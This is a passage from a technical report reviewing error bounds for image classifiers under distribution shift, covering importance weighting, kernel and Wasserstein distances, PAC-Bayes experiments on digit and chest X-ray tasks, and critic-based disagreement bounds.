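Developers rarely know w, so they usually have to estimate it. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio is bounded or that it is unbounded but known exactly. Breitholtz and Johansson could treat their weights as exact because they built the shift themselves, and they warn that even a small error in estimated weights could greatly affect the bound.

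A common way to estimate density ratios is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from the target, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). Changing p from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the weight from 99 to 199, so the largest weights, which matter most, are also the least certain.

For estimated weights ŵ, Enabe and Provasi show that

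| R_T(h) − E_S[ ŵ(x) ℓ(x, y) ] | ≤ E_S| w(x) − ŵ(x) |.

More labelled source data does not shrink the right-hand side, which can't be measured without the true w. The estimated error can also be too low. In the brightness example, suppose a developer estimates the weight of level 2 as 1.5 instead of 2, and the weight of level 3 as 2/3 instead of 1/3. The average weight is still 1, as it should be, but the weighted error is 0.3 when the target error is 0.4. With enough source data, a bound that uses these weights settles near 0.3, even at a high confidence level.

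Enabe and Provasi tried to prevent such errors by training a network to estimate w under constraints. The average weight had to be 1, and the weighted source data had to reproduce chosen averages of the target data. They first tested the network on a single normally distributed feature, with 10,000 examples from each domain and a known true ratio. Even there, the estimated weights missed the accuracy target they had set in advance. When they increased the shift, the network underestimated the largest weights, which tends to make a bound too low.

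They then computed 95% bounds for six shifts in real tabular data. Five moved a predictor of income from one US state to another, and one moved a predictor of bank customers' responses to a later period. The median bound was 0.298, well below 0.5. On the three shifts where the share of positive labels was about the same in both domains, the bound exceeded the measured target error in all ten runs. On the other three, where that share differed by 0.06, 0.14 and 0.42, it did so in four, three and zero runs respectively.

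Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to a change in the labelling rule and conclude that the certificate works. They may be right, but the experiment cannot establish this. The share of positive labels can change under pure covariate shift, for example if the target has a larger share of people likely to earn high incomes. The computed bounds also left out the theorem's term for errors in the weights, and large errors in the weights would produce the same failures. In either case, someone with only unlabelled target data would have seen an informative bound and no sign that it was wrong.

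The effective sample size is not a reliable warning either. On the same six shifts, two standard kernel methods with default settings produced nearly constant weights and an effective sample size of about 97% of the actual sample size. Estimating the weights with a domain classifier gave between 9% and 28%. A method that fails to detect the shift therefore produces the largest effective sample size. Every technique that uses estimated density ratios has this weakness, including weighted conformal prediction, which produces sets of plausible labels instead of error bounds.

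### Distances that need no overlap

When target images lie outside the source domain, no weighting of the source images can represent them. A developer can still assume that a model's error rate changes gradually between similar images, and measure how far apart the source and target images are.

Let g(x) be the probability that h mislabels input x. Under covariate shift, g is the same function in both domains, so R_T(h) − R_S(h) is the average of g over target inputs minus its average over source inputs. If g belongs to some family of smooth functions, this difference is at most the largest difference for any function in the family. That largest difference is the distance between the two input distributions, and it depends on the family chosen.

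The kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity score k(x, x′), such as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2κ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter κ sets how quickly it falls. The square of the distance is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

where x and x′ are independent source inputs, and z and z′ are independent target inputs. A computer can estimate this from unlabelled images without searching over networks. Breitholtz and Johansson add the MMD to McAllester's bound, together with a sampling margin that is about 0.04 for 50,000 images from each domain and δ = 0.05. Nothing multiplies the KL.

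The proof assumes that g belongs to the family of functions that defines the MMD, which are those with a norm of at most 1 in a space determined by the kernel. With the kernel above, such a function can change by at most ‖x − x′‖/κ between two inputs. If g has a norm of B, the MMD in the bound must be multiplied by B. A classifier's error rate often breaks the assumption, because it can jump from 0 to 1 where the classifier changes its answer, and no function in the family has a jump. The assumption can still hold in practice if inputs near the jumps never occur.

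The Wasserstein distance W₁(S, T) is the smallest average distance that someone would have to move the source inputs to turn their distribution into the target's. It suits functions with a limited slope. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant), then

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + L · W₁(S, T).

Both bounds depend on how g behaves between and beyond the source inputs, where nobody has labels. In the example with 2,000 brightness levels, the source contains only even levels and the target only odd ones. With brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, W₁ is about 1/2,000. A model can be right on every even level and wrong on every odd one. The true slope is then about 2,000 and the Wasserstein bound is 1, which matches the model's error rate on the target. A developer who judged the slope from the source data, where the error rate looks flat, would put it near 0 and obtain a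 bound near 0.

Breitholtz and Johansson acknowledge that the smoothness assumption cannot be tested without overlap, and they compare it to the assumption that the joint error is small. Smoothness is more plausible when there are physical reasons to expect it. For example, a slightly brighter scan of the same patient should have the same label. But that argument barely applies to the colour-inverted scans from Mount Sinai's emergency department, which are very far from the originals in pixel-by-pixel distance.

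### A certificate from verified slopes

Part of the slope comes from the network, and software can analyse the network. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, build a bound on this idea. Verification tools pass ranges of values through a network layer by layer and prove an upper limit L_f on how quickly its output can change. The limit may be far too high, but it is never too low, and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of weights. If the loss changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of output, their theorem states that under covariate shift

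R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + L_ℓ · L_f · W₁(S, T),

where the two risks are average losses. The error rate itself does not qualify as the loss, because it jumps, but a loss that rises gradually and is never below the error rate can stand in for it.

The theorem as stated is false. The counterexample to Zhao and colleagues' upper bound also applies here. If one rule makes all source scans negative and all target scans positive, a model that always answers "negative" is wrong on every target scan. But its output never changes, so L_f is 0 and the bound equals the source error, which is also 0. The proof limits how the loss changes when the prediction changes, but overlooks that the label probabilities change from one input to another as well. Including them gives a correct version for two labels and a loss between 0 and 1:

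R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + (L_ℓ · L_f + L_y) · W₁(S, T),

where L_y is the fastest rate at which the probability of a positive label changes with the input. No analysis of the network can verify L_y, because it is a fact about patients and scans.

Gokavarapu and colleagues give no numerical bound for a trained network. Their worked example of a shift uses a linear model with one input, where the added term is the size of the model's weight times the distance between the two samples. A rough calculation suggests that this term would be large for images. The calculation uses a loss that is 0 only when the score is at least 1 on the correct side, and that rises to 1 as the score falls to 0. If two images with opposite labels are a distance D apart and both have zero loss, their scores differ by at least 2, so L_f is at least 2/D. The added term is then at least 2W₁/D. It can be below 0.1 only if W₁ is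 less than D/20, even with a perfect verifier and with L_y left out.

For 32 by 32 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.02 moves each image a distance of 0.64. A radiologist might not notice this change, but it could use up the whole allowance. D would have to be at least 12.8 for every pair of original and brightened images, and the greatest possible distance between any two images is 32.

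### Moving to learned features

Pixel distances are a poor measure of what matters in a scan, so it is natural to compare the domains using the features that a network computes. The weight of a feature value z is the average of w(x) over the source inputs that produce it, so the maximum and mean square of the feature weights cannot exceed those of w(x). But the covariate shift assumption can fail for the features even when it holds for the inputs.

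The brightness example shows this. Suppose a feature merges levels 2 and 3. The merged value has probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 in the source and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 in the target, so its weight is 1, and β∞ falls from 2 to 1.5. But level 3 is positive and level 2 is negative, so 60% of the scans with the merged value are positive in the source and only 20% in the target. The deployed rule classifies all of these scans as positive. Weighting by the feature gives an estimated target error of 0.2, the same as the source error, but the true target error is still 0.4.

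Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, separate the two effects. For a classifier that works on features,

R_T(h) ≤ β_z R_S(h) + E_T| f_T(z) − f_S(z) |,

where β_z is the largest density ratio between the feature distributions, and f_T(z) and f_S(z) are the shares of positive labels at z in the two domains. Unlabelled data say something about β_z. The second term resembles the labelling difference in Zhao and colleagues' bound, and a developer cannot measure it where target inputs lie outside the source.

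Their formula also shows that training only needs to keep β_z below some limit. It need not make the feature distributions identical, which forces errors when the domains have different label frequencies. For the pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana, they prove in effect that a β_z of about 1.5 allows a classifier with no errors in either domain. Replacing a ratio of 999 or more between images from two hospitals with one of about 1.5 would remove almost the whole penalty on the sample-size term.

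However, as in Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, another set of features can do equally well on both measures while matching healthy target patients with sick source patients. Wu and colleagues say that how to guarantee the right match is still an open question. Their guarantee assumes that features change gradually with the input, that inputs with different labels are well separated, and that target inputs connect to regions the source covers. Under these conditions, the guarantee can hold for some target inputs that the source could never produce, but the conditions on the data again concern regions without labels.

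Features can safely replace the full images when they keep every difference between the domains. If two hospitals differed only in the ages of their patients, then among patients of the same age the images would have the same distribution at both. The density ratio would depend on age alone, and a developer could estimate it reliably from two lists of ages. D'Amour and colleagues point out that overlap in such features guarantees overlap in the full data. A developer can partly check the features with unlabelled images. If a classifier can tell which hospital an image came from among patients of the same age, then age doesn't capture every difference between the hospitals. A classifier could almost certainly do this for Mount Sinai and NIH, whose images carry different metal markers.

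## What happened when whole bounds were computed

Finding out whether a bound is useful for a particular network requires computing every term on the same task and checking the total. Breitholtz and Johansson did this for image classifiers in a study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2022. The original authors had not computed the whole value of any of the 25 bounds in the survey. Some had computed one or more of the terms, but generally for models simpler than neural networks.

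### From 25 bounds to four

Two requirements ruled out almost all of the 25 bounds. Of these, 22 contain a term that needs target labels even when covariate shift and overlap both hold. This term is usually the joint error or a closely related quantity. The survey also marks 16 as intractable for neural networks, mostly because they require a search over all models in the class.

Three of the 25 bounds have no unmeasurable term. Two of these, a 2010 bound by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri and a 2012 bound by Zhang, Zhang and Ye, describe the richness of the model class by covering numbers or a similar quantity, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Replacing these quantities with the VC dimension gives a vacuous result. The third, a bound by Germain and colleagues that multiplies shared mistakes by β∞, is therefore the only one of the 25 that a developer could have used as published.

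Breitholtz and Johansson kept the ideas behind the other two bounds but replaced their sample-size terms with McAllester's. The 2010 bound became the importance-weighted bound, and the 2012 bound became the MMD bound, which adds a kernel distance between the source and target inputs. For comparison, they computed Germain and colleagues' additive bound, which contains λ_ρ, and supplied the target labels it needs.

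### Two tasks with a known shift

Each task mixes two image collections in known proportions, so the density ratio is known. The first task uses MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, which blends such digits with patches of photographs. The source contains one-twelfth of the MNIST-M zeros and eleven-twelfths of the plain zeros. The MNIST-M share rises by a twelfth with each digit, reaching ten-twelfths for the nines. The remaining images form the target, so a zero on a photographic background is 11 times as likely in the target as in the source.

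The network has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the background is a misleading cue. In the source, 25% of the low digits and 67% of the high ones have a photographic background, compared with 75% and 33% in the target. A rule that used only the background would have an error of about 0.29 in the source and 0.71 in the target.

The second task uses chest X-rays. The source is the CheXpert collection plus a random 20% of ChestX-ray14, 246,072 images in all, and the target is the other 89,696 images from ChestX-ray14. The network has to recognise images labelled "No Finding". Here too β∞ is about 11.

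Breitholtz and Johansson trained LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units, and the much deeper ResNet50. They shrank or padded the images to 32 by 32 pixels for most experiments. They trained each network for one pass through part of the source data, often 30%, to obtain a data-dependent prior, then continued for five passes through all of the source data to obtain the posterior. They computed the bounds at ten points in the first of these five passes and after each later one, and repeated nearly everything with five random seeds. None of the networks adapted to the target during training, so the experiment resembles a hospital checking a finished model.

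### The values

When the priors were chosen without data, all four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks. The sample-size term was the main cause, as it is for deep networks without domain shift. In two of the bounds, β∞ made this term 11 times larger.

With data-dependent priors, some of the bounds fell below 1. The additive bound was the lowest on both tasks. The importance-weighted bound was close behind and was the tightest of those that need no target labels. Breitholtz and Johansson present the values as curves rather than in a table, but they describe the importance-weighted bound as tight in this setting. The other two bounds were looser, and Breitholtz (2023) remarks in *Towards practical and provable domain adaptation*, a thesis that includes the study, that they were hard to keep tight even on the digits.

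The statement in the study's abstract that all the bounds are vacuous does not contradict this, because it describes the first round, which used uninformed priors. The next sentence of the abstract introduces data-dependent priors as the remedy.

The bounds were loose for different reasons:

| Bound | Needs target labels | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Yes | λ_ρ while KL is small, then KL |
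| Importance-weighted | No | KL times β∞, growing with training |
| Multiplicative | No | Shared source mistakes and KL, both times β∞ |
| MMD | No | The kernel distance at first, then KL |

The additive bound ranked first, but this is of little use to a hospital because, with a good prior and a narrow posterior, most of what remains in the bound can be λ_ρ, the term that requires target labels. The importance-weighted bound does well for a better reason. When training barely moves the network away from the prior, the KL term nearly vanishes, and the weighted source error equals the target error on average.

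The kernel distance in the MMD bound depends only on the two sets of images, so training doesn't reduce it. Measuring it on learned features might make it smaller, but the covariate shift assumption could then fail.

Breitholtz and Johansson also asked whether a developer could use the bounds to decide when to stop training. The network with the lowest bound was generally not the one with the lowest target error, because KL keeps rising while the network is still improving. The mismatch was smaller for larger architectures. The bounds looked more promising for choosing between architectures, since they were consistently lower for the networks that performed well. But the study compared only three architectures, all trained the same way, and Breitholtz and Johansson call the result inconclusive.

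Two smaller experiments varied the set-up. In the first, training the prior on some of the data gave lower bounds than using none, but the bounds rose again when too little data was left to evaluate them. In the second, larger input images seemed to lower ResNet50's target error, but the lowest bound did not consistently fall with it. The second experiment used a single seed, and its fixed number of training passes may explain the result.

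### A favourable test

Breitholtz and Johansson deliberately chose easy conditions, reasoning that bounds that fail under covariate shift and overlap are unlikely to work elsewhere. The failures with uninformed priors are therefore convincing, but the successes are weaker evidence of how the bounds would perform at a new hospital, mainly because the experiments used exact weights.

In the X-ray task, the CheXpert images never occur in the target, so their weight is 0. The ChestX-ray14 images in the source all have a weight of about 11. The weighted source error is therefore the ordinary error on those images, of which there are about 22,400 before any are set aside for the prior. The factor β∞ reduces the effective sample size to the same number, because 246,072 divided by 11 is about 22,400. So the importance-weighted bound is McAllester's bound computed on labelled images from the target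 distribution, and the CheXpert images contribute only to training. A developer with these labelled images could set aside 10,000 of them and apply the hold-out bound, with a margin of 0.012, but a hospital with no labelled images of its own could not do this.

When the weights are known exactly, the developer can keep each held-out source example with probability w(x)/β∞. Under covariate shift and overlap, the kept examples are labelled draws from the target distribution. With β∞ = 11, this keeps about 909 of 10,000 examples and gives a hold-out margin of 0.041. Weighting all 10,000 and applying Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.135. The bound from the kept examples also covers the one network in use and contains no KL term. With exact weights, the PAC-Bayes part of the calculation is therefore useful mainly when labels are too scarce to hold any out. If the weights have to be estimated, the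 estimation errors affect both methods, and the experiment does not measure how large they would be.

β∞ was also favourably small. For the two hospitals that Zech and colleagues' network could tell apart, β∞ is at least 999, and the same KL would add about 90 times as much to the bound as it does when β∞ is 11.

Nobody can compute the posterior's average error exactly for a deep network. Breitholtz and Johansson estimated it from five pairs of random networks and describe no margin for the error in that estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a two-sided margin for ten networks at δ = 0.05 would be 0.43, enough to make most results uninformative. About 740 networks would reduce it to 0.05. The estimate was probably off by far less than 0.43, because networks drawn from a narrow posterior tend to make similar numbers of mistakes. Still, without a margin, the plotted curves are estimates of the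 bounds and have no definite confidence level.

Another reason the MMD curves are too low is that the kernel distance was estimated from a finite sample, with no correction for sampling error. The theorem's correction would add about 0.03 on these tasks, but it applies to a more precise estimator than the one used. Taking the largest value over several kernel widths, however, raised the values.

At least one choice made the importance-weighted and MMD bounds larger than necessary. The search for the best γ in McAllester's bound covered only seven values, with none between 0.5 and 0.99. If the weighted error is 0.2 and β∞(KL + ln(1/δ))/n_S is 0.01, the importance-weighted bound is 0.42 at γ = 0.5 and 0.71 at γ = 0.99, but 0.28 at γ = 0.8. A finer search would loosen the bound very little, because the number of values tried enters it only through a logarithm.

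The remaining choices have mixed effects:

- Stopping after five passes keeps KL small and so flatters the bounds, though longer training might have given better networks.
- Small images discard detail that a radiologist would use, which probably raises the error. They would also make density ratios easier to estimate, but this experiment had no need to estimate them.
- Having only two classes makes the task easier, but it also lowers the value that a bound must beat.
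- The noise in the weights usually adds mistakes, so the number probably overstates the error of the network without noise, which the guarantee doesn't formally cover.

### More than two classes

The additive and multiplicative bounds cannot simply be carried over to tasks with more labels. Both rely on exactly one of two disagreeing models being wrong, and with three or more labels both can be. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, returned to the older approach with a divergence and a joint error. In this report's notation, their bound is

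R_T(ρ) ≤ R̂_S(ρ) + E_ρ[d_h] + λ̂ + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n_T/δ)) / 2n_T ).

Here d_h is the largest difference, over all h′ in H, between how often h′ disagrees with h on the source sample and on the target sample. The term λ̂ is the smallest sum of errors that any one model in H achieves on the two samples.

The denominator of the last term contains n_T, the number of unlabelled target inputs, because the proof compares the source sample directly with the target sample and only then moves to the target distribution. The prior therefore has to be independent of the target sample but, unusually, not of the source sample, so a developer can train it on every labelled source example without setting any aside for the bound.

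But the other two terms now cause the difficulty. If the network can fit any labels on the two samples together, as large networks often can, some h′ agrees with h on every source image and disagrees with it on every target image. Then d_h is exactly 1 and the bound is vacuous. Some network also fits both sets of labels perfectly, so λ̂ is 0, and it would still be 0 if all the target labels were reversed. A small λ̂ is therefore weak evidence that the two domains share a labelling rule, unless the class is too simple to memorise the samples.

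Sicilia and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on digits, photographs and drawings of objects, product reviews, and sentences with different logical connections. Some models were linear, and others were four-layer networks, often using features from a larger pretrained network. They obtained the bound's terms in quite different ways and report them separately, without a total.

To bound λ̂, they trained a model on both samples, using the target labels. The model's summed error on the two samples is a valid upper bound on λ̂, and it was usually close to 0. Most of the values above about 0.3 came from the language tasks. They also bounded the joint error on the true distributions, which required held-out data and a margin. Those bounds were much more spread out, and many were large.

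They could only approximate the divergence. For d_h, they trained a second network, h′, to agree with h on one sample and to predict h's second-ranked label on the other. This search may miss the best h′, in which case the estimate is too low to give a valid bound. They had no true value to compare against, so they checked whether larger estimates went with larger gaps between source and target error. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the orders match perfectly and 0 means there is no relation.

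| Data | Divergence over all pairs of models | Divergence for the given model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Sentence connections | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Photographs and drawings | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Product reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |

A statistic designed only to detect shifts reached 0.29 on all the data, and the disagreement term from Germain and colleagues' binary bound reached 0.27. The divergences therefore contain information about which shifts are harmful, but it is unreliable on images. On the digits, the estimates clustered near 1. Even a perfect ranking would not make the estimates usable as terms in a guarantee, because a ranking does not show whether each value is high enough.

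Averaging d_h over the posterior would mean training a second network for each of perhaps a hundred randomly drawn ones. Sicilia and colleagues avoid this by using only the network at the centre of the posterior and adding a flatness term, which is the gap between that network's error and the posterior's average error, summed over the two samples. In more than 4,000 experiments the term averaged 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Measuring it requires target labels, so a developer would have to assume that it is small. The low values also suggest that a bound for networks with noisy weights, like those in Breitholtz and Johansson's experiment, is often nearly right for the network without the noise, although nobody tested this on their tasks.

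Sicilia and colleagues also applied their terms to domain-adversarial training on the digits. Solutions with a larger KL had a smaller λ̂, but training then reduced the divergence by less, so improving one term tended to worsen others. The sample-size term can also be too large for the bound to be useful. They limited each sample to 5,000 images, and with a KL of 46,000, their illustrative figure for a training setting, that term alone would be 2.1. They suggest collecting much more unlabelled data, which would reduce this term but not the divergence.

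### After 2022

Breitholtz concludes in the thesis that existing theory has no tight, computable bound for neural networks when overlap fails. Breitholtz instead proposes using extra information available for both domains during training, such as a box drawn around the relevant part of an image. The assumptions of covariate shift and overlap then have to hold only for the contents of the box, and those contents must be enough to determine the label. An expert can at least discuss whether a box contains everything that matters, but Breitholtz acknowledges that for the X-ray task this is neither obvious nor guaranteed.

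Enabe and Provasi computed complete bounds in 2026, first in a case where they knew every quantity exactly. The input was one normally distributed feature whose mean shifted by 0.5, and the model had one adjustable parameter. They used the true density ratio and a version of the bound that holds at every sample size at once, so a developer can check it repeatedly and stop at any time. The bound was between 0.08 and 0.12 with 100 examples and between 0.03 and 0.05 with 1,000, for a true target loss of about 0.02. It never failed in 100 runs. The KL in this test was only about 2, whereas an ordinary deep network's can be in the thousands or millions. They report that this version also passed its test on real tabular data, where they had to estimate the weights. The only failure they record is that the version for a single sample size fixed in advance missed its coverage target, because of the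 shifts that changed the label frequencies.

The certificate of Gokavarapu and colleagues has not yet been computed in full. Besides the slope of the network, it needs an upper confidence limit on the Wasserstein distance between the domains. They leave open how to obtain this limit, because the answer depends on the number of dimensions and on how often extreme inputs occur.

Apart from work that trains a critic to find the worst plausible labelling, no study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have computed a complete adaptation bound for a deep image classifier. The values from 2022 predate the small certificates that Lamb and colleagues obtained for language-model judges. Combining an adaptation bound with a certificate of this kind looks feasible in principle. Their smallest judge takes 80 bits to describe, which gives a margin of about 0.03 with the 28,984 examples in the Aegis benchmark.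 If the judge moved to a domain with exactly known weights and a β∞ of 11, selection by w(x)/β∞ would leave about 2,600 of those examples, and the margin would rise to about 0.11.

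## Bounds that search for the worst plausible labelling

The HΔH bound is vacuous for deep networks because it has to allow for a network that agrees with h on source images and reverses h's answers on target images. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, also search for a model, called the critic, that contradicts h on the target. But they allow only critics that are simple functions of what h has already computed, and these often can't reverse every answer.

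### From an identity to a bound

Suppose a single rule y* gives the correct label in both domains. For any other model h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = R_T(h, h′) − R_S(h, h′).

A mistake is a disagreement with y*, so the discrepancy between h and y* is exactly the amount by which the target error exceeds the source error:

R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Δ(h, y*).

This identity holds for any model and any number of labels. In the example with four brightness levels, the source error was 0.2 and the target error was 0.4, so Δ(h, y*) is 0.2.

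A developer without target labels cannot compute Δ(h, y*), but can use unlabelled inputs to compute Δ(h, h′) for any h′. So the developer trains a critic h′ to make Δ(h, h′) as large as possible. If the resulting Δ(h, h′) is at least as large as Δ(h, y*), then R_T(h) is at most R_S(h) + Δ(h, h′). In the brightness example, the threshold rule with the largest discrepancy happens to be the correct rule, so the bound is exactly 0.4.

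With finite samples, and on the assumption that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′), the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T) ).

The developer computes the first two terms on examples that were not used to train h or the critic. The sample term follows from Hoeffding's inequality. It has a factor of 4 because each source example counts towards both h's errors and its disagreements with the critic, so its contribution ranges from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1. For n_S = n_T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the term is √(5,000 × 4.605 / 2,000,000), or about 0.11. A model with a source error of 0.03 and a critic's discrepancy of 0.10 would then have a bound of 0.24. With 10,000 examples from each domain, the sample term falls to 0.034. The formula does not include a KL term or the number of parameters in h.

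The bound can be informative where the HΔH bound is not. Suppose each scan has two features, opacity and brightness. All source scans are dark and all target scans are bright, and half the scans in each domain have high opacity. The model h calls a scan positive if its opacity is high, which is correct for every source scan. A linear rule on brightness separates the domains perfectly, so for linear models the HΔH term is 1. A linear critic that agrees with h on the dark scans can call all the bright scans positive, or all of them negative, but it can't reverse h's label on every bright scan. It can disagree with h on at most half of them, so the largest discrepancy is 0.5. If half of the target scans were dark, the HΔH term would be 0.5 and the critic's discrepancy 0.25.

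### What "almost provable" amounts to

If the true labels of the bright scans were reversed, h would be wrong on all of them, and the bound of 0.5 would be false. Only the assumption Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′) excludes that case. Adding R_S(h) to both sides gives R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Δ(h, h′), which is the bound without its sample term, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out. They prove that sampling error will rarely invalidate the bound, but they assume that the critic's labelling is at least as damaging as the true one.

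One advantage of the equivalence is that the assumption is no stronger than the conclusion needs. The assumption helps if people can judge it more easily than they could judge the target error directly, and Rosenfeld and Garg argue that they can. The developer trains the critic to make h appear inaccurate, whereas nobody chose the true labelling for that purpose. They remark that if true labellings were chosen against models, models would score 0% on new domains, which hardly ever happens. The critic also doesn't have to resemble the true labelling, as long as it implies at least as large an increase in error.

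Rosenfeld and Garg also cite evidence that a linear classifier on a network's existing features can be accurate in a new domain if it is fitted with the right labels. This suggests that the linear critics often include something close to y*. If they include y* itself, the best critic automatically satisfies the assumption. However, this evidence is about features, the hundreds or thousands of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Most of their results use critics that take only the logits as input (the network's final scores, one per label), and those critics form a much smaller class.

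If every possible critic were allowed, the assumption would be safe but the bound would be useless. The best unrestricted critic disagrees with h wherever an input is more likely in the target than in the source. For the two hospitals that Zech and colleagues' network could tell apart, this critic's discrepancy would be at least 0.998. The bound is small only because the class of critics is limited, and a developer cannot tell from the data how far they can safely limit it.

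The case against the assumption is clearest when the features no longer distinguish the domains. In Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the features have the same distribution in both domains, but the source error is 0 and the target error is 1. Any critic that uses those features disagrees with h equally often in both domains, so all discrepancies are 0 and the bound consists of the sample term alone.

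Domain-adversarial training pushes networks towards this situation. A critic can be used as a domain classifier by labelling an input "target" whenever the critic disagrees with h. With equal numbers of inputs from each domain, its accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. If training keeps every such classifier below 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy Δ above 0.10, however large the target error is. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore predicted that their bound would be less reliable for such networks.

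Ordinary training can lose the same information. When a feature merges brightness levels 2 and 3, the merged value is equally common in both domains, so only level 4 can contribute to the best critic's discrepancy. That discrepancy is 0.1, which makes the bound 0.3 before the sample term, below the true error of 0.4.

The identity also requires the same labelling rule in both domains. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, derive a version without this requirement, but it includes the joint error λ again as an extra term. They then set λ to 0 by assuming a common rule, as Rosenfeld and Garg do. That assumption would be doubtful for Mount Sinai, whose software counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia.

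### Tests on benchmark shifts

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including photographs and drawings of objects, satellite images, and tissue slides from several hospitals. They trained networks with two domain-adversarial methods and with three methods that don't try to hide the domain, which this report calls ordinary training. They set δ to 0.01.

For comparison, they included methods that estimate target accuracy without trying to bound it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed one of the best known, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The developer chooses a confidence measure, for example the probability that the network gives to its chosen label, and sets a threshold so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the network's error rate on those examples. The estimated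 target error is the share of target inputs below the same threshold. For example, if the network mislabels 3% of held-out source images and 3% have confidence below 0.8, the threshold is 0.8. If 12% of target images fall below 0.8, the estimated target error is 12%.

In the table, coverage is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the computed number. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two.

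| Method | Coverage, ordinary | Mean error, ordinary | Coverage, domain-adversarial | Mean error, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 1.000 | 0.281 | 1.000 | 0.192 |
| Critic on logits | 0.989 | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Critic on logits, no sample term | 0.756 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.064 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.183 | 0.084 |
| Average confidence | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.017 | 0.108 |

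For ordinary training, the logit bound failed in one of 90 cases, and only by 0.001. No earlier adaptation bound had come close to this on so many deep networks without using target labels. But the bound is still loose for many purposes. In a typical case, a hospital whose model has a true error of 0.05 might get a bound of 0.20 with logits or 0.33 with features. Some of the looseness comes from small samples. A few shifts had only 68 target test images, which makes the sample term alone at least 0.18.

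As predicted, the logit bound did worse for domain-adversarial networks. It failed in a quarter of cases, although δ was set at 1%. When it failed, it was too low by 0.053 on average, compared with about 0.10 for average thresholded confidence.

The row without the sample term gives reason to doubt ordinary training too. In 24% of cases, the source error plus the critic's discrepancy was below the true error, by 0.072 on average. With 1,000 target images, the standard error of a measured error rate is at most 0.016, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of these shortfalls. The sample term seems to have often made up for a critic whose discrepancy was too small. If so, collecting more data would make the bound less reliable, because the sample term would shrink while the critic's discrepancy stayed too small.

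Rosenfeld and Garg instead interpret the failures as sampling accidents, spread randomly among the shifts. They also showed that anyone with target labels can check the assumption afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, they could be almost certain that it held for 55.7% when using features and 25.7% when using logits. The check was inconclusive for the rest.

Rosenfeld and Garg also chose logits based on the benchmarks, after seeing that logits gave smaller bounds that still held. When they instead kept fewer and fewer combinations of features, the bounds shrank further until many were false. How quickly the critic learned to agree with h on the source gave a partial warning, but this is a rough correlation and not a test.

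### Estimates without a guarantee

Average thresholded confidence gave estimates that were, on average, more than twice as close to the true error as the logit bound. But they were too low in 70% of the ordinary cases, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that such estimators underestimate the error by more as the true error grows, so they are least reliable when the error is high and a warning is most needed.

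Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator can work for every shift. Without knowledge of the classifier, its target accuracy can be determined only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine how the target labels depend on the inputs. Suppose that half of all source scans show a shadow, and that pneumonia is present in 80% of scans with a shadow and 20% of those without. In the target, 32% of scans show a shadow. The share of target patients with pneumonia is then 39.2% under covariate shift and 20% under label shift. A model that always answers "no pneumonia" therefore has an error of either 0.392 or 0.2, depending on the type of shift, even though the available data are identical. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports the same obstacle for sets of plausible labels that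 must be reliable for each label separately.

More recent estimators use outside information. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the network's predictions with those of a large pretrained model, such as CLIP, which matches images to text, and measure how well the network agrees with the combination. They argue that a network's own confidence and consistency become misleading under shift, since it can be consistently wrong. Their estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points over 18 test sets, against 6.72 for the next best method. A second model with different training could expose mistakes that no critic built on the first network's features would find. But the method gives only an estimate, with no bound on its error.

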